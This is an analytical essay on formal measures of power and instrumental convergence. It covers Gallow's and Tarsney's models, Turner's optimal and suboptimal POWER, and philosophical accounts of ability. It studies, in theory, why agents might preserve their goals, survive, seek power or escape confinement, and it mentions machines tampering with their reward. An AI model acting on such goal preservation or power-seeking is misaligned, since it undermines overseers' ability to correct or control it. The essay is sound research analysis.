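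The third bias supports one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her a single outcome. If the values of these three outcomes are independent and identically distributed, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

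In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. Their argument has little effect on Gallow's calculation, because Sia compares future worlds by the desires she has now.

Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either.

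Gallow's results also depend on a measure over goals, and an unusual one. He includes Sia's own acts in the description of each world and treats her desires about different worlds as independent. Getting coffee after earning money and getting coffee without earning any are then separate outcomes, and how much Sia wants one doesn't indicate how much she wants the other. Very few desires in this space amount to wanting coffee by whatever route, but goals of that kind are the ones that make resources useful. Gallow defends this measure by arguing against assuming that an agent doesn't care how it gets what it wants. That is reasonable, but most goals that people would give a machine treat many routes as equivalent.

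A commenter argued that most random utility functions would make control over the future valuable, so most agents would gather intelligence, technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what random desires would favour in that case, and that it matters whether the agent sticks to a plan or decides afresh at each stage.

### A partial defence

Tarsney also assumes ignorance of the agent's goals but reaches a more favourable verdict. He replaces MDPs with finite decision trees and lets an agent's utility function assign any values to the final outcomes. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and an observer's probabilities for its goals meet three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes does not change a utility function's probability, every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and the agent is almost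 certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he does not require the utilities to be independent.

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and each position in a tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from. Tarsney equates power with the size of this set and defines four ways one set can be larger than another. He also distinguishes three grades of convergence for a choice between two positions. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

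| Sense of "more power" | Condition on the larger set | Strongest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It contains all the lotteries in the smaller set, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | It contains the smaller set entirely inside its boundary | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It contains a copy of the smaller set with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | It contains such a copy entirely inside its boundary | Strict |

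If the smaller set of lotteries lies in the interior of the larger one, the agent is certain to choose the larger set, because it can always improve on the smaller set's best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the result is still in the larger set. If the smaller set is only included in the larger one, the choice is less certain. Some agents will prefer one of the extra lotteries, but others will find their favourite in both sets and choose between the sets at random.

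Permuted inclusion resembles the symmetry that the theorems about optimal policies require, and an example with three outcomes shows how little an extra option may add. If the agent goes up, it gets the first outcome with probability 1/2, the second with 1/3 and the third with 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries:

| Course | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
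| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Lottery A is the upper branch with the first two outcomes swapped, so going down offers a copy of the upper branch as well as lottery B. But every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and every agent with the opposite preference will go down, so each branch has a probability of one half. Lottery B benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway, so adding it doesn't make going down more likely.

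The stronger relations affect what an agent will risk. If one position is above another by interiority, any random agent will accept some chance of a bad outcome to reach the higher one. For example, an agent that values the more powerful position at 0.8, the weaker one at 0.7 and failure at 0 will try for the more powerful position as long as its chance of failing is below 12.5%.

Tarsney uses these relations to defend some of the items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has a single lottery, and if a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival can only add to its set. Free information can't shrink the set either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. He and Gallow disagree about cognitive enhancement because they make different assumptions. Tarsney counts what an agent could do with better information, assuming that gathering it costs nothing and that only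 final outcomes matter. In Gallow's model, Sia may care about how an outcome is reached, and she may be unable to foresee what an improved version of herself will do. Tarsney accepts that his assumptions are idealised, and that real options will rarely if ever stand in the relations of inclusion or interiority, because almost every choice rules something out.

### Positions that power cannot rank

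Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank every pair of positions and predict what a random agent is likely to choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the first, it can eliminate one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the others.

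An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other nine, prefers the first position, where it can eliminate the bad outcome. Its expected utility is 1 there and 11/12 in the second position. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Observers who know equally little about *which* outcomes an agent likes can therefore make opposite predictions, each with probability close to 1, if they disagree about *how many* it likes.

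This makes Habryka's worry more precise. His example was a distribution biased towards being switched off, and permutations deal with that kind of bias by treating all outcomes alike. But permuting a utility function never changes how many outcomes it rates highly, so an easy-to-please agent stays easy to please throughout its *orbit*, the set of all the permuted versions of its utility function. When the environment lacks the symmetries that the theorems require, we can reach different conclusions for different orbits, so we have to judge which orbits are realistic.

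The difficulty shrinks as the power on offer grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can do no better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose that an agent could bring about any outcome with probability 0.99, and that its utilities run from 0 to 1. That power would be worth at least 0.99 to it. To get it, the agent would accept a 39% risk of the worst possible outcome if its present prospects were worth 0.6, but only about a 4% risk if they were worth 0.95.

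Tarsney therefore thinks that the convergence results are more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. They may reveal little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are nowhere near absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. He also considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. If such agents are possible, no goal could be absolutely convergent, but he suggests that a truly ignorant observer should think this aversion no more likely than an attraction, so the weaker tendencies might still hold. He does not claim that real systems will have random goals, and he allows that their values may predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

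Like POWER, his four relations count every strategy open to the agent, whether or not it has a way to find the best one.

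## Opportunities that exist but cannot be found

Someone buying a lottery ticket always has a winning policy, which is to pick the winning ticket. POWER counts this policy, just as it counted the right code for the robot's kitchen door, even though nobody would say the buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues use the lottery case in their appendix to show that POWER can give surprising results.

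Whether an agent can find its best opportunities can change which of two positions ranks higher. Suppose a shop sells ten labelled goods, a stall next door offers a million sealed boxes, and a customer may take one item from either. If the customer's reward for each item is an independent draw between 0 and 1, the best of the ten goods is worth 0.91 on average and the best of the boxes 0.999999, so the stall has the higher optimal value. But a customer who can't see into the boxes can expect only 0.5 from the stall, the same as if it had a single box, and would do much better in the shop.

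In his June 2020 talk as TurnTrout, Turner described a person about to be shot by a dozen soldiers. Intuitively, this person has almost no power. Turner thought that average optimal value would probably still be quite high, because human brains are not secure systems and some strange sequence of movements would probably incapacitate everyone who saw it. The optimal policy for almost any goal would start with those movements and then pursue the goal without interference from the soldiers.

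Readers of TurnTrout's talk disagreed about whether such movements exist. One replied "What?", while another pointed to epilepsy and said it would be surprising if there were no way to disable a given person's brain by having them look at you. Epilepsy is weak evidence here, since the same movements have to work on everyone. Even if each soldier independently had a 90% chance of being disabled, all twelve would be disabled only 28% of the time. But the objection to optimal value doesn't depend on this example. A beginner may have a winning line in a chess endgame and still lose to a stronger player because the beginner can't see it.

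### How well this agent could do

Turner's remedy was to measure how well a particular agent could achieve many goals, rather than how well they could be achieved in principle. He treats the agent as running a learning algorithm, which takes a history of observations and a goal and produces a policy. We hold the algorithm and history fixed, vary the goal, and calculate how well each resulting policy would do from the present situation. The agent's power is the average of these results.

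A human algorithm facing the soldiers might produce pleading, a bribe or an attempt to run for the trees, whether the goal is to write a novel or to get home for dinner. These mostly fail, so the algorithm's average success across goals is low. The strange movements don't raise that average because the algorithm never produces them. Turner describes them as not "cognitively accessible".

He thought this approach would also make sense of power in a universe where everyone will only ever take one course of action. A person with one goal follows one policy, but we can still ask what policy the same algorithm would have produced for another goal.

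Another standard would count the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use, whoever the agent is. A superintelligent machine that earns a fortune gains power by that standard, but it may gain very little by Turner's, for the same reason that a fortune doesn't raise a farsighted agent's POWER. The human standard is closer to how an onlooker would describe the machine, but it is less informative about what the machine can do.

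One reader suggested a related way to penalise a machine for gaining power. As the reader described it, the existing approach measured how well a perfect maximiser could pursue a variety of goals in the machine's place. The reader proposed measuring how well the machine *expects* that it would pursue those goals itself. If it takes one step towards a button that would make it omnipotent, it expects to take more steps, so it already receives a large penalty for the first.

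This differs from Turner's proposal when an agent misjudges itself. A gambler with a worthless betting system expects to win, but his algorithm produces policies that lose. Turner's approach is based on how those policies would turn out.

### The safe and the large number

An agent can fail to find a good policy because it lacks information or because it lacks computation. Turner's cases don't separate the two.

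Suppose a clerk stands in front of a safe and doesn't know that its combination is 17, 42, 88. There are a million possible combinations of three numbers from 0 to 99, and one wrong entry locks the safe permanently. Like the robot at the keypad, the clerk lacks information, and in an ordinary MDP the optimal value is again the full value of the contents.

The usual way to correct this is a partially observable MDP, in which a policy can respond only to what the agent has observed. Let V(π, c) be the value of policy π when the combination is c. The two models then evaluate the clerk's position differently:

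Fully observed: E over c of [ max over π of V(π, c) ]

Partially observed: max over π of [ E over c of V(π, c) ]

The first expression uses the best policy for each combination and averages the results. The second uses a single policy for all the combinations she can't tell apart. If the contents are worth 1, the first expression equals 1 and the second equals one millionth, because even an optimal agent must now guess. POWER can still average over goals after taking the maximum, because the agent knows its goal, but it has to average over combinations before taking the maximum.

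The partially observed model also handles intermediate cases well. If a colleague tells the clerk the first two numbers, her chance rises to 1 in 100. If the safe allows unlimited attempts at ten seconds each, she is certain to open it within 116 days. How much reason she has to try depends on how much she discounts delayed rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999 per attempt, the expected value of trying is only about a thousandth of the value of getting the contents immediately.

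Now suppose the safe displays the product of two prime numbers and opens for anyone who enters the smaller one. If the display shows 8,051, the clerk can try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on until she reaches the twenty-third prime, 83, which divides it exactly. If each prime has 300 digits, no publicly known method would find the smaller one in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. The displayed number still determines its factors, so the clerk has all the information she needs but lacks the computation to find them.

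Making the environment partially observable doesn't solve this problem. A policy is then any function from observations to actions, and one of these functions maps each such product to its smaller prime factor. That function exists even if nobody has a practical way to compute it, so an optimal agent opens the safe at once.

A modeller could get a more sensible answer by leaving the display out of the model and treating the primes as a random secret. This might be a fair approximation for a single attempt within a minute. But it leaves out something the clerk can see, and it implies that a faster computer or a year of thought would never help her. It also makes 8,051 as hard to factor as the 600-digit number, unless the modeller decides in advance which numbers she can factor. Deciding that means adding facts about her computation by hand, which the model was supposed to do without.

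Turner's informal proposal allows both limits. When someone asked him how to impose them, he suggested restricting the algorithm's information by giving it only a certain amount of history, or restricting its computation by stopping its search after a certain time.

### What the ticket buyer and the captive lack

The lottery is a problem for POWER only if the winning ticket is already fixed at the time of sale, as with scratch cards. The buyer is then in the same position as the clerk in front of the first safe, and modelling partial observation gives the right answer. If a machine mixes the balls after the sale, an MDP can represent the draw as a chance transition. Every ticket then has the same small probability of winning, so the optimal policy does no better than any other way of choosing a ticket.

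A lottery resembles the factoring case only under unusual rules. For example, the organisers might publish a program that determines the winner but takes a year to run, and sell tickets for only a week. After their lottery example, Turner and colleagues correctly add that people generally can't compute optimal policies for arbitrary objectives, but in most lotteries unlimited computation wouldn't help the buyer. The more formal example that follows in their appendix also begins with missing information, because the agent hasn't yet learned which actions lead where. Turner and colleagues leave partially observable environments to future work.

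The captive lacks both. The captive can see the soldiers' faces but not the wiring of their brains, so even an optimal agent would have to choose movements knowing little about the brains they were meant to affect. Optimal value might already be low in a model that included this ignorance. How low would depend on whether any movements work on nearly everyone.

Suppose the captive now receives a complete scan of all twelve brains, so nothing relevant is hidden any more. If a disabling sequence exists, an optimal agent would find it from the scans, and average optimal value would return to the high level Turner had in mind. The captive would be no better off, because no human could work out the movements from the scans in time. One reader imagined doing something like backpropagation through the human mind, tracing a desired effect back to the input that would produce it. That calculation requires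 a model of the brain, but having the model doesn't give the captive the means to carry it out. This version of the case therefore supports a measure that accounts for an agent's computation as well as its evidence.

### Does "can" require "knows how"?

In philosophy, Weatherson (2024) discusses a case similar to the first safe in *Power*, considering whether Lupin can unlock a phone whose passcode is 220348. Anyone can physically type those digits, but knowing the code lets Lupin unlock the phone *deliberately*, as a rational action rather than by a lucky guess. Weatherson adds in a note that anybody might unlock the phone by hitting random numbers, but saying that Lupin can unlock it means that he has a method that would work if he used it.

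The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) attributes a similar distinction to Alfred Mele. A person who rolls a six with a fair die had the *simple* ability to roll a six. An *intentional* ability requires some control over the result, though philosophers disagree about how much. The clerk who doesn't know the combination has the simple ability to open the safe but not the intentional one.

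Anthony Kenny's example of a pack of cards shows why the simple sense is not enough for many purposes. Kenny can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't pick a red card on request, and he can't pick a black one on request either. If being able to do something just meant doing it in some suitable possible situation, this would be impossible, because in any situation where he picks a red or black card, he either picks a red card or picks a black card.

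Mark Brown responded by making ability depend on sets of possible situations. Roughly, Kenny is able to draw a red card only if a single choice produces one in every situation he has to allow for. For every arrangement of the pack, some choice gets him a red card, but no single choice works for all of them. The order of "every" and "some" changes here as it does between the two formulas for the safe. Logicians who study strategies likewise distinguish having a strategy that guarantees a result from knowing which strategy it is.

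But Brown's condition doesn't exclude the factoring case, because a single rule, "enter the smaller factor", works for every number on the display. To exclude it, we have to ask what the clerk would do. The traditional *conditional analysis* of ability says that someone can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. By this test the clerk can't open either safe, because she would almost certainly fail if she tried. Turner's proposal has a similar form, since it gives an agent's algorithm a goal and looks at what would follow.

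The well-known counterexamples to the conditional analysis are less damaging to Turner's proposal. For example, a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses presumably still had the ability to make it. Romy Jaster's version avoids this counterexample by requiring success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the agent intends to act. Averaging over outcomes has much the same effect, since one missed putt lowers the average only slightly.

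Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, who would succeed in taking one if he chose to but is unable to make that choice. Similarly, an agent might do well by Turner's measure at a goal that nothing could ever lead it to adopt. This kind of inability matters a great deal to whether Lehrer's man is free to take the sweet, but it matters less for a measure of power that deliberately averages over goals the agent doesn't have.

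In another revision, Matthew Mandelkern and two co-authors propose that someone can do a thing if there is a "practically available" action such that trying to do it would result in their doing the thing. The clerk is physically able to enter 17, 42, 88. If that is enough to make the action practically available, she can open the safe, but she can't if she must also be able to identify it as the right action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mandelkern and his co-authors don't try to reduce practical availability to anything simpler, so their definition leaves the disagreement about her case unresolved.

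Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and Possibility*, argues that ability statements are systematically ambiguous. On one reading, doing something by accident is enough to show that one can do it, while the other reading requires more. The stronger reading, he says, plays a central role in normative contexts. If a child were trapped in a safe, nobody would blame her for failing to open it, even though she could physically enter the right numbers. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz raises a puzzle about such cases. What a person ought to do seems to depend on her evidence, and "ought" seems to imply "can", yet she might lack information about what she can do.

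It is sometimes unclear whether an agent is able to do something. Schwarz, discussing a paper by Santorio, describes Ava, a mediocre darts player about to throw. People often reject the claim that she is able to hit the bullseye, although she obviously might hit it. Santorio's theory starts from the observation that denying some claims of this kind also sounds wrong. We can measure power numerically without deciding whether Ava is "able" to hit the bullseye. If she has a 5% chance of hitting it when she tries, we include that chance in the average.

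On at least one common understanding of ability, a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. A retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope may still know how to ski and be able to teach it. Turner's proposal handles this case because it evaluates a policy's results, and a plan to ski down the mountain would have bad results for the instructor, however well they understood the technique.

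### Abilities that go unused

The opposing view starts from the almost universally accepted premise that an unused ability is still an ability. A person can raise her arm while leaving it at her side, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The dispositional view, which Morriss and Pansardi discuss in *Power*, treats power in the same way. Turner's proposal is compatible with this because it counts everything an agent would manage to do if it had a reason to, including things it never does.

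The disagreement is about opportunities that an agent would miss even if it looked for them. *Ability, control, and chance* defends an *effective* reading of "can", on which some ability claims are true even though success is hardly robust. Suppose a lift can carry 5,000 kg only when the temperature is between 0 and 1 degrees Celsius. The lift can still carry 5,000 kg in this sense, since one only has to cool the air. Because a lift has no knowledge, this sense of "can" doesn't require any.

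By the same reasoning, the clerk can open the safe, since she only has to enter the right numbers. If someone tells her the combination, neither the safe nor her hands will have changed, and she could naturally say that she could have opened it all along. In that sense, the opportunity existed before she knew the combination. But that doesn't help much in predicting what she was likely to get out of the safe that morning.

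The appropriate sense of power depends on what the measure is for. Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, wanted a theory that would help with questions such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country. A measure would be useless for this purpose if it counted every citizen as able to disable the government's guards with some undiscovered sequence of gestures, because it would make ministers and prisoners almost equally powerful.

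A bank deciding how to protect its vault has more reason to count opportunities that nobody has found yet, because it may not know what a burglar has learned or how long they have worked on the problem. No policy can earn more than the optimal one, so optimal value is an upper limit on what any burglar could achieve, including one who learns more later. The limit can be very loose. In a fully observed model, a combination lock gives no protection, because some policy enters the right numbers on the first attempt.

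## Power relative to what an agent can work out

To measure what an agent can actually achieve, we need to describe what it knows how to do. In an appendix to the 2021 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues do this with a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy. They describe this policy informally as the best one the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER is POWER computed with the policies that pol returns instead of optimal ones.

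The idea is close to one in a talk by Turner (as TurnTrout), where a learning algorithm turns a history of observations and a goal into a policy. Here the history is not an input, so each policy function pol describes the agent at one stage of its learning. A clerk who has tried ten keys in a lock has one policy function, and she may have a different one after trying an eleventh.

The function also leaves out why the agent lacks a better policy. Whether the clerk doesn't know the safe's combination or can't factor the 600-digit number on its display, pol returns policies that almost certainly fail to open the safe. One definition therefore covers both missing information and missing computation, but a modeller has to know which policies the agent would follow before using it.

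### From a reward function to a number

For a state *s* and a discount rate γ, the definition is

POWER_pol(s, γ) = E[ lim (1 − γ\*) × V(π, R, s′, γ\*) ], where π = pol(R, γ)

Here V(π, R, s′, γ\*) is the expected discounted reward, under the reward function R and the discount rate γ\*, of following the policy π from the next state s′. The limit is taken as γ\* approaches γ. When γ is below 1, we can calculate the whole expression in five steps:

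1. Draw a reward function R from the chosen distribution.
2. Give R and γ to pol, which returns a policy π.
3. Let π choose an action in *s*, and let the environment determine the next state s′.
4. Calculate the value of following π from s′ onwards, and multiply it by 1 − γ.
5. Average the results over all the random draws.

As in ordinary POWER, the result leaves out the present reward and is a weighted average per step. The limit only matters when γ is 1. The total reward is then usually infinite and 1 − γ is zero, so their product is undefined. The limit still exists and equals the long-run average reward per step. The policy stays the same as γ\* approaches 1 because the input to pol is γ, not γ\*.

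The policies that pol returns may choose actions at random, but they depend only on the present state. This is enough to represent the laboratory robot when it stands in the corridor without the code to the kitchen door. Suppose the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0.3 in the library. The robot's best available policy is to enter one of the 10,000 codes at random, which takes it to the kitchen with probability 0.0001 and to the library otherwise. It stays in whichever room it reaches, so step 4 gives that room's reward. The average over its guesses is 0.30007, while an optimal policy would get 1.

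If the library is worth more, the robot goes there. Averaged over uniform rewards, the corridor has a suboptimal POWER of about 0.50002. This is only 0.00002 more than the off state's 0.5, compared with a difference of 0.17 when the robot has the code.

Optimal POWER is the special case in which pol returns an optimal policy for every reward function and discount rate. The earlier formula subtracts the present reward R(s) from the optimal value of *s* and multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/γ. Since the optimal value of *s* is R(s) plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state, this leaves (1 − γ) times that expected value, which is what the five steps calculate for an optimal policy. No policy can do better than an optimal one, so suboptimal POWER is never higher than optimal POWER.

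Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as before, with suboptimal POWER in place of POWER.

### An environment with two hidden options

The appendix gives an example in which the two measures rank two positions in opposite orders. An agent starts at a fork with 10^(10^10) actions (a 1 followed by ten billion zeros), half leading left and half leading right. It has the same number of actions at each of the two positions beyond the fork, and all of them lead to end states, which the agent can never leave. At the left position, half the actions lead to end state A and half to end state B. At the right position, exactly one action leads to end state D, exactly one leads to end state E, and all the others lead to end state C.

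The agent does not know at first which actions lead where, so it tries actions at random in a simulator and sees the results. Each run has a 1/4 chance of ending in A, a 1/4 chance of ending in B, and just under a 1/2 chance of ending in C. After twenty runs, the agent has a better than 99% chance of having reached all three. It has practically no chance of finding D or E. Even if it had tried a billion billion times a second since the Big Bang, it would have made fewer than 10^36 attempts, a negligible fraction of the total.

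Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its average reward, so only the end state matters. On the left, an optimal policy goes to the better of A and B, which is worth 2/3 on average. On the right, it goes to the best of C, D and E, which is worth 3/4. Optimal POWER is therefore higher on the right. Because the right contains a copy of everything on the left, one of Turner and colleagues' theorems implies that it has at least as much POWER for most permutations of any bounded reward distribution, not just the uniform one.

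An agent might know everything about the environment except how to reach D and E. It can still choose between A and B on the left, so its power there is 2/3. On the right it can only go to C, which is worth 1/2 on average, so this agent has more power on the left.

The same kind of permutation argument now favours the left. If a reward distribution makes C worth more to this agent, on average, than the choice between A and B, then swapping the rewards of A and C lets the agent reach the better reward on the left and puts the worse one on the right. So for every permutation that favours the right, there is another that favours the left.

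The 1/2 on the right is an average over all reward functions, including those for which the agent would have gone left, because suboptimal POWER measures how well an agent with a randomly drawn goal would do from that position. When the agent chooses the right, C is the best of the three end states it can reach, and its reward averages 3/4.

### What the agent does at the fork

An optimal policy goes right whenever the best of the five end states is C, D or E, which happens for 3/5 of reward draws. The agent that can't find D or E goes right only when C is better than both A and B, which happens for 1/3 of draws. An observer who used optimal policies to predict this agent would expect it to go right for most draws, but it goes left for 2/3 of them.

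The agent goes the wrong way for 4 in 15 reward draws, those in which D or E is the best end state overall but A or B is the best one the agent can reach. Its average loss is only 1/12, because the best of three uniform rewards averages 3/4 and the best of five averages 5/6. An agent can therefore get nearly as much reward as an optimal one and still tend to make the opposite choice.

The agent's knowledge of the environment is also almost perfect. If it believed that every action on the right led to C, it would be wrong about only two of the 10^(10^10) actions. A standard test of its predictions on randomly chosen actions would almost certainly find no mistakes. But because of those two mistakes, the agent would not know about two of the three options on the right, which would reduce its POWER there by a third.

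On AXRP, Turner said that an agent that knows how to bring about some outcomes, but not the power-seeking ones, will of course not seek power. This is true here if power means optimal POWER, since the agent usually goes to the position with less of it. But the agent's ignorance only changes which position it tends to choose. It still tends to choose the one where it can achieve more, so it does tend to seek power by the suboptimal measure.

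### How much the agent would need to know

The ranking can reverse only if the agent's policies fall far enough short of optimal ones. Turner (2022) proves in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that if pol always returns a policy within ε of optimal, measured as average reward per step, then suboptimal POWER is also within ε of optimal POWER. So if one action leads to strictly more optimal POWER than another, their ranking stays the same whenever ε is smaller than the gap. In the example, the gap is 3/4 − 2/3, or 1/12. The agent that can't find D or E has an average shortfall of 1/4 on the right, and the shortfall is 1 when D is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Turner notes that ε may have to be extremely small, so he doubts that these results are of much practical interest.

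Turner and colleagues don't calculate how much the agent would have to learn before the right became the better position again. The arithmetic in the rest of this passage is therefore an addition to their example. Suppose the agent knows each of the two rare actions independently with probability *q*. It then has one, two or three options on the right:

| Rare actions known | Probability | POWER on the right |
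|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − q)² | 1/2 |
| One | 2q(1 − q) | 2/3 |
| Both | q² | 3/4 |

Multiplying each probability by the corresponding POWER and adding the results gives

1/2 + q/3 − q²/12

The left always has 2/3. The two are equal when q² − 4q + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Above this value, the right has more POWER on average.

With 1,000 actions on the right instead of 10^(10^10), an agent that tried them in order would need about 586 attempts to reach this threshold. An agent that picked them at random, with repeats allowed, would need about 880. A computer could do either search very quickly, so the reversal would soon disappear. With 10^(10^10) actions, the agent would still have to try about 59% of them, which is why the original example uses such an enormous number.

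The threshold applies to an observer who knows how much the agent has searched but not what it has found. Any particular agent either knows a rare action or doesn't. If it knows only one, it has two options on each side, and both positions have a power of 2/3. If it knows both, the position on the right has more power.

The required share is much smaller when there are more hidden options. Suppose a thousand different actions on the right each led to a separate rare end state. The right would overtake the left once the agent had about a 0.14% chance of knowing each action. It would then know between one and two of them on average, which would give it enough options there to match the two on the left. A position with a vast number of hidden opportunities can therefore be better even for an agent that will find very few of them.

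The agent in the example can't find D and E because it has no information about where to look. A large number of actions isn't enough to make an option hard to find. There are ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers, but anyone who has a friend's number can call that friend on the first try. If the agent knew that the rare actions were the first and last on a numbered list, it would find both in two tries. Without such a pattern, even telling the agent which actions to take would be cumbersome, since an arbitrary action's number would be about ten billion digits long.

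### Changing position and changing policy

Turner and colleagues use three versions of pol to show how an agent's power grows as it learns. With pol₁, the agent knows nothing and acts at random. With pol₂, it knows everything except how to reach D and E. With pol₃, it knows the whole environment and can solve it, so it always follows an optimal policy. The table gives POWER for each version with uniform rewards and γ = 1, and also for an agent that knows one rare action.

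| Agent | At the fork | On the left | On the right | Goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random (pol₁) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows neither rare action (pol₂) | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Knows one rare action | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Follows an optimal policy (pol₃) | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

Each row shows how the agent's position affects its power when its policies stay the same. With pol₂, going left gives it 1/6 more POWER than going right. Each column shows how its power changes as it learns in one place. At the fork, its POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4 once it learns to reach the three easy end states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. Turner and colleagues therefore say that bounded agents can gain power both by improving pol and by seeking suboptimal POWER within the environment.

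How much an agent gains from learning depends on where it is. Discovering both rare actions adds 1/12 to its POWER at the fork and 1/4 on the right, but nothing on the left, where it can no longer use them. The measure ranks positions without counting these gains, because each pol describes what the agent can do with its present knowledge. The 1/2 on the right, for example, excludes anything the agent might discover after it arrives.

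An agent can also improve pol without observing anything new. Until she does the division, the clerk whose safe displays 8,051 may have no better policy than guessing. Once she has found the factor 83, her policy function returns policies that open the safe. Her power has increased, even though neither the safe nor her position has changed.

This helps with a question that Rob Miles asked Turner (TurnTrout) after the talk. We want to say that an agent confined to a box gains power when it gets out, but if it can already think of a good plan for escaping, it seems to have that power while still inside. Turner agreed that this is the big issue with defining power by optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs about the future shouldn't expect its power to rise, because its present estimate already accounts for what may happen, but it can still be surprised. If Turner thought escaping the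 box was too hard and someone then let him out, he would see himself as having much more power only after his release.

Suppose the right code would take the agent from the box directly to either of two rooms, and all three places have independent uniform rewards. Optimal POWER inside the box is 3/4, because an optimal policy enters the code whenever one of the rooms is better. An agent with no practical way to find the code has a suboptimal POWER of 1/2, because it can only stay in the box. If someone opens the door, its suboptimal POWER rises to 3/4 because its position has improved. If it instead works out the code, its suboptimal POWER rises to 3/4 before it moves, because its policies have improved. Optimal POWER stays at 3/4 in both cases.

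The same reasoning gives an account of money that is closer to the everyday one. Earning a fortune doesn't raise the optimal POWER of a farsighted agent that already knew how to earn it, but most people don't know how. If one of them unexpectedly inherits a fortune, their suboptimal POWER rises because they can carry out plans that were previously beyond them. They might gain just as much from learning a trade that would earn the same amount, although more slowly.

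### Policies that ignore the goal

The random agent, pol₁, has a POWER of 1/2 in every position, including the right, where an optimal policy would have 3/4. Turner and colleagues explain that pol₁ returns the same policy for every reward function, and any single policy averages 1/2 when each state's reward is drawn from a uniform distribution.

The positions can be equal even without randomness. Suppose an agent goes to A whenever it can and otherwise to C, whatever its reward function. It reaches its destination reliably, but its POWER is also 1/2 in all three positions. Extra options are useful to an agent only if changing its goal would sometimes change which option it takes.

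Extra options can even hurt the agent, since the formal definition doesn't require pol to choose well. If pol always returned the worst possible policy, the agent would get 1/3 on the left and 1/4 on the right, because the lowest of three rewards tends to be smaller than the lowest of two.

The positions are equal for the random agent only because every state has the same average reward. Suppose C is always worth 1 and the other rewards are still uniform. On the right, random actions almost always lead to C, so the agent's POWER there is almost 1, compared with 1/2 on the left. The agent is no better at pursuing a goal on the right than it was before, but it is now very likely to reach a high-reward state there.

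## Objections to measuring power by findable policies

Suboptimal POWER is only as informative as the policy function it uses. When Turner first presented the idea in a 2020 talk under the name TurnTrout, listeners asked where such a function would come from, whether real systems have one, and how it could account for an agent that is about to learn something.

### Which policies count as findable

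Ben Pace said that the notion of attainable policies seemed to be "doing a lot of work". Turner first answered by fixing a level of intelligence. He imagined giving many different reward functions to an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, either by the Legg-Hutter metric (a proposed score for how well an agent does across many environments) or by some more ordinary standard. Pace replied that he still had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human could find. He saw the same difficulty with machines. At some point a system might discover how to tamper with its own reward or start taking more control of the world, and he didn't know how to measure when it could find such plans.

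An agent's level of intelligence is too coarse a measure to show which policies it can find. For example, a locksmith and an accountant might get the same intelligence score, but only the locksmith could open a safe.

Turner also suggested limiting the algorithm's history and search time, though he added that he had no clean answers yet. These limits may be more useful than he claimed, because once we have a particular algorithm, a policy is findable if the algorithm returns it for some goal within the limits. Nobody has to go through all possible policies and sort them.

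But someone still has to choose the limits, and a small change in them can have a large effect. The clerk whose safe displays 8,051 has to try 23 primes, the last of which is the factor 83. If each division takes her ten seconds, she needs three minutes and 50 seconds. With a limit of three minutes, her policy function returns a guess, and with a limit of four minutes it returns a policy that opens the safe. Calculating her power for a range of limits would therefore be more informative than settling on one.

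Pace's worry about machines is largely about jumps of this kind. To find one in advance, we would have to run the machine's algorithm for longer than anyone has yet run it. With people we don't have the algorithm, so we can only ask them to try. If someone succeeds, we know the policy was findable, but ten failures don't show that an eleventh attempt would fail.

### Systems with no place to put a goal

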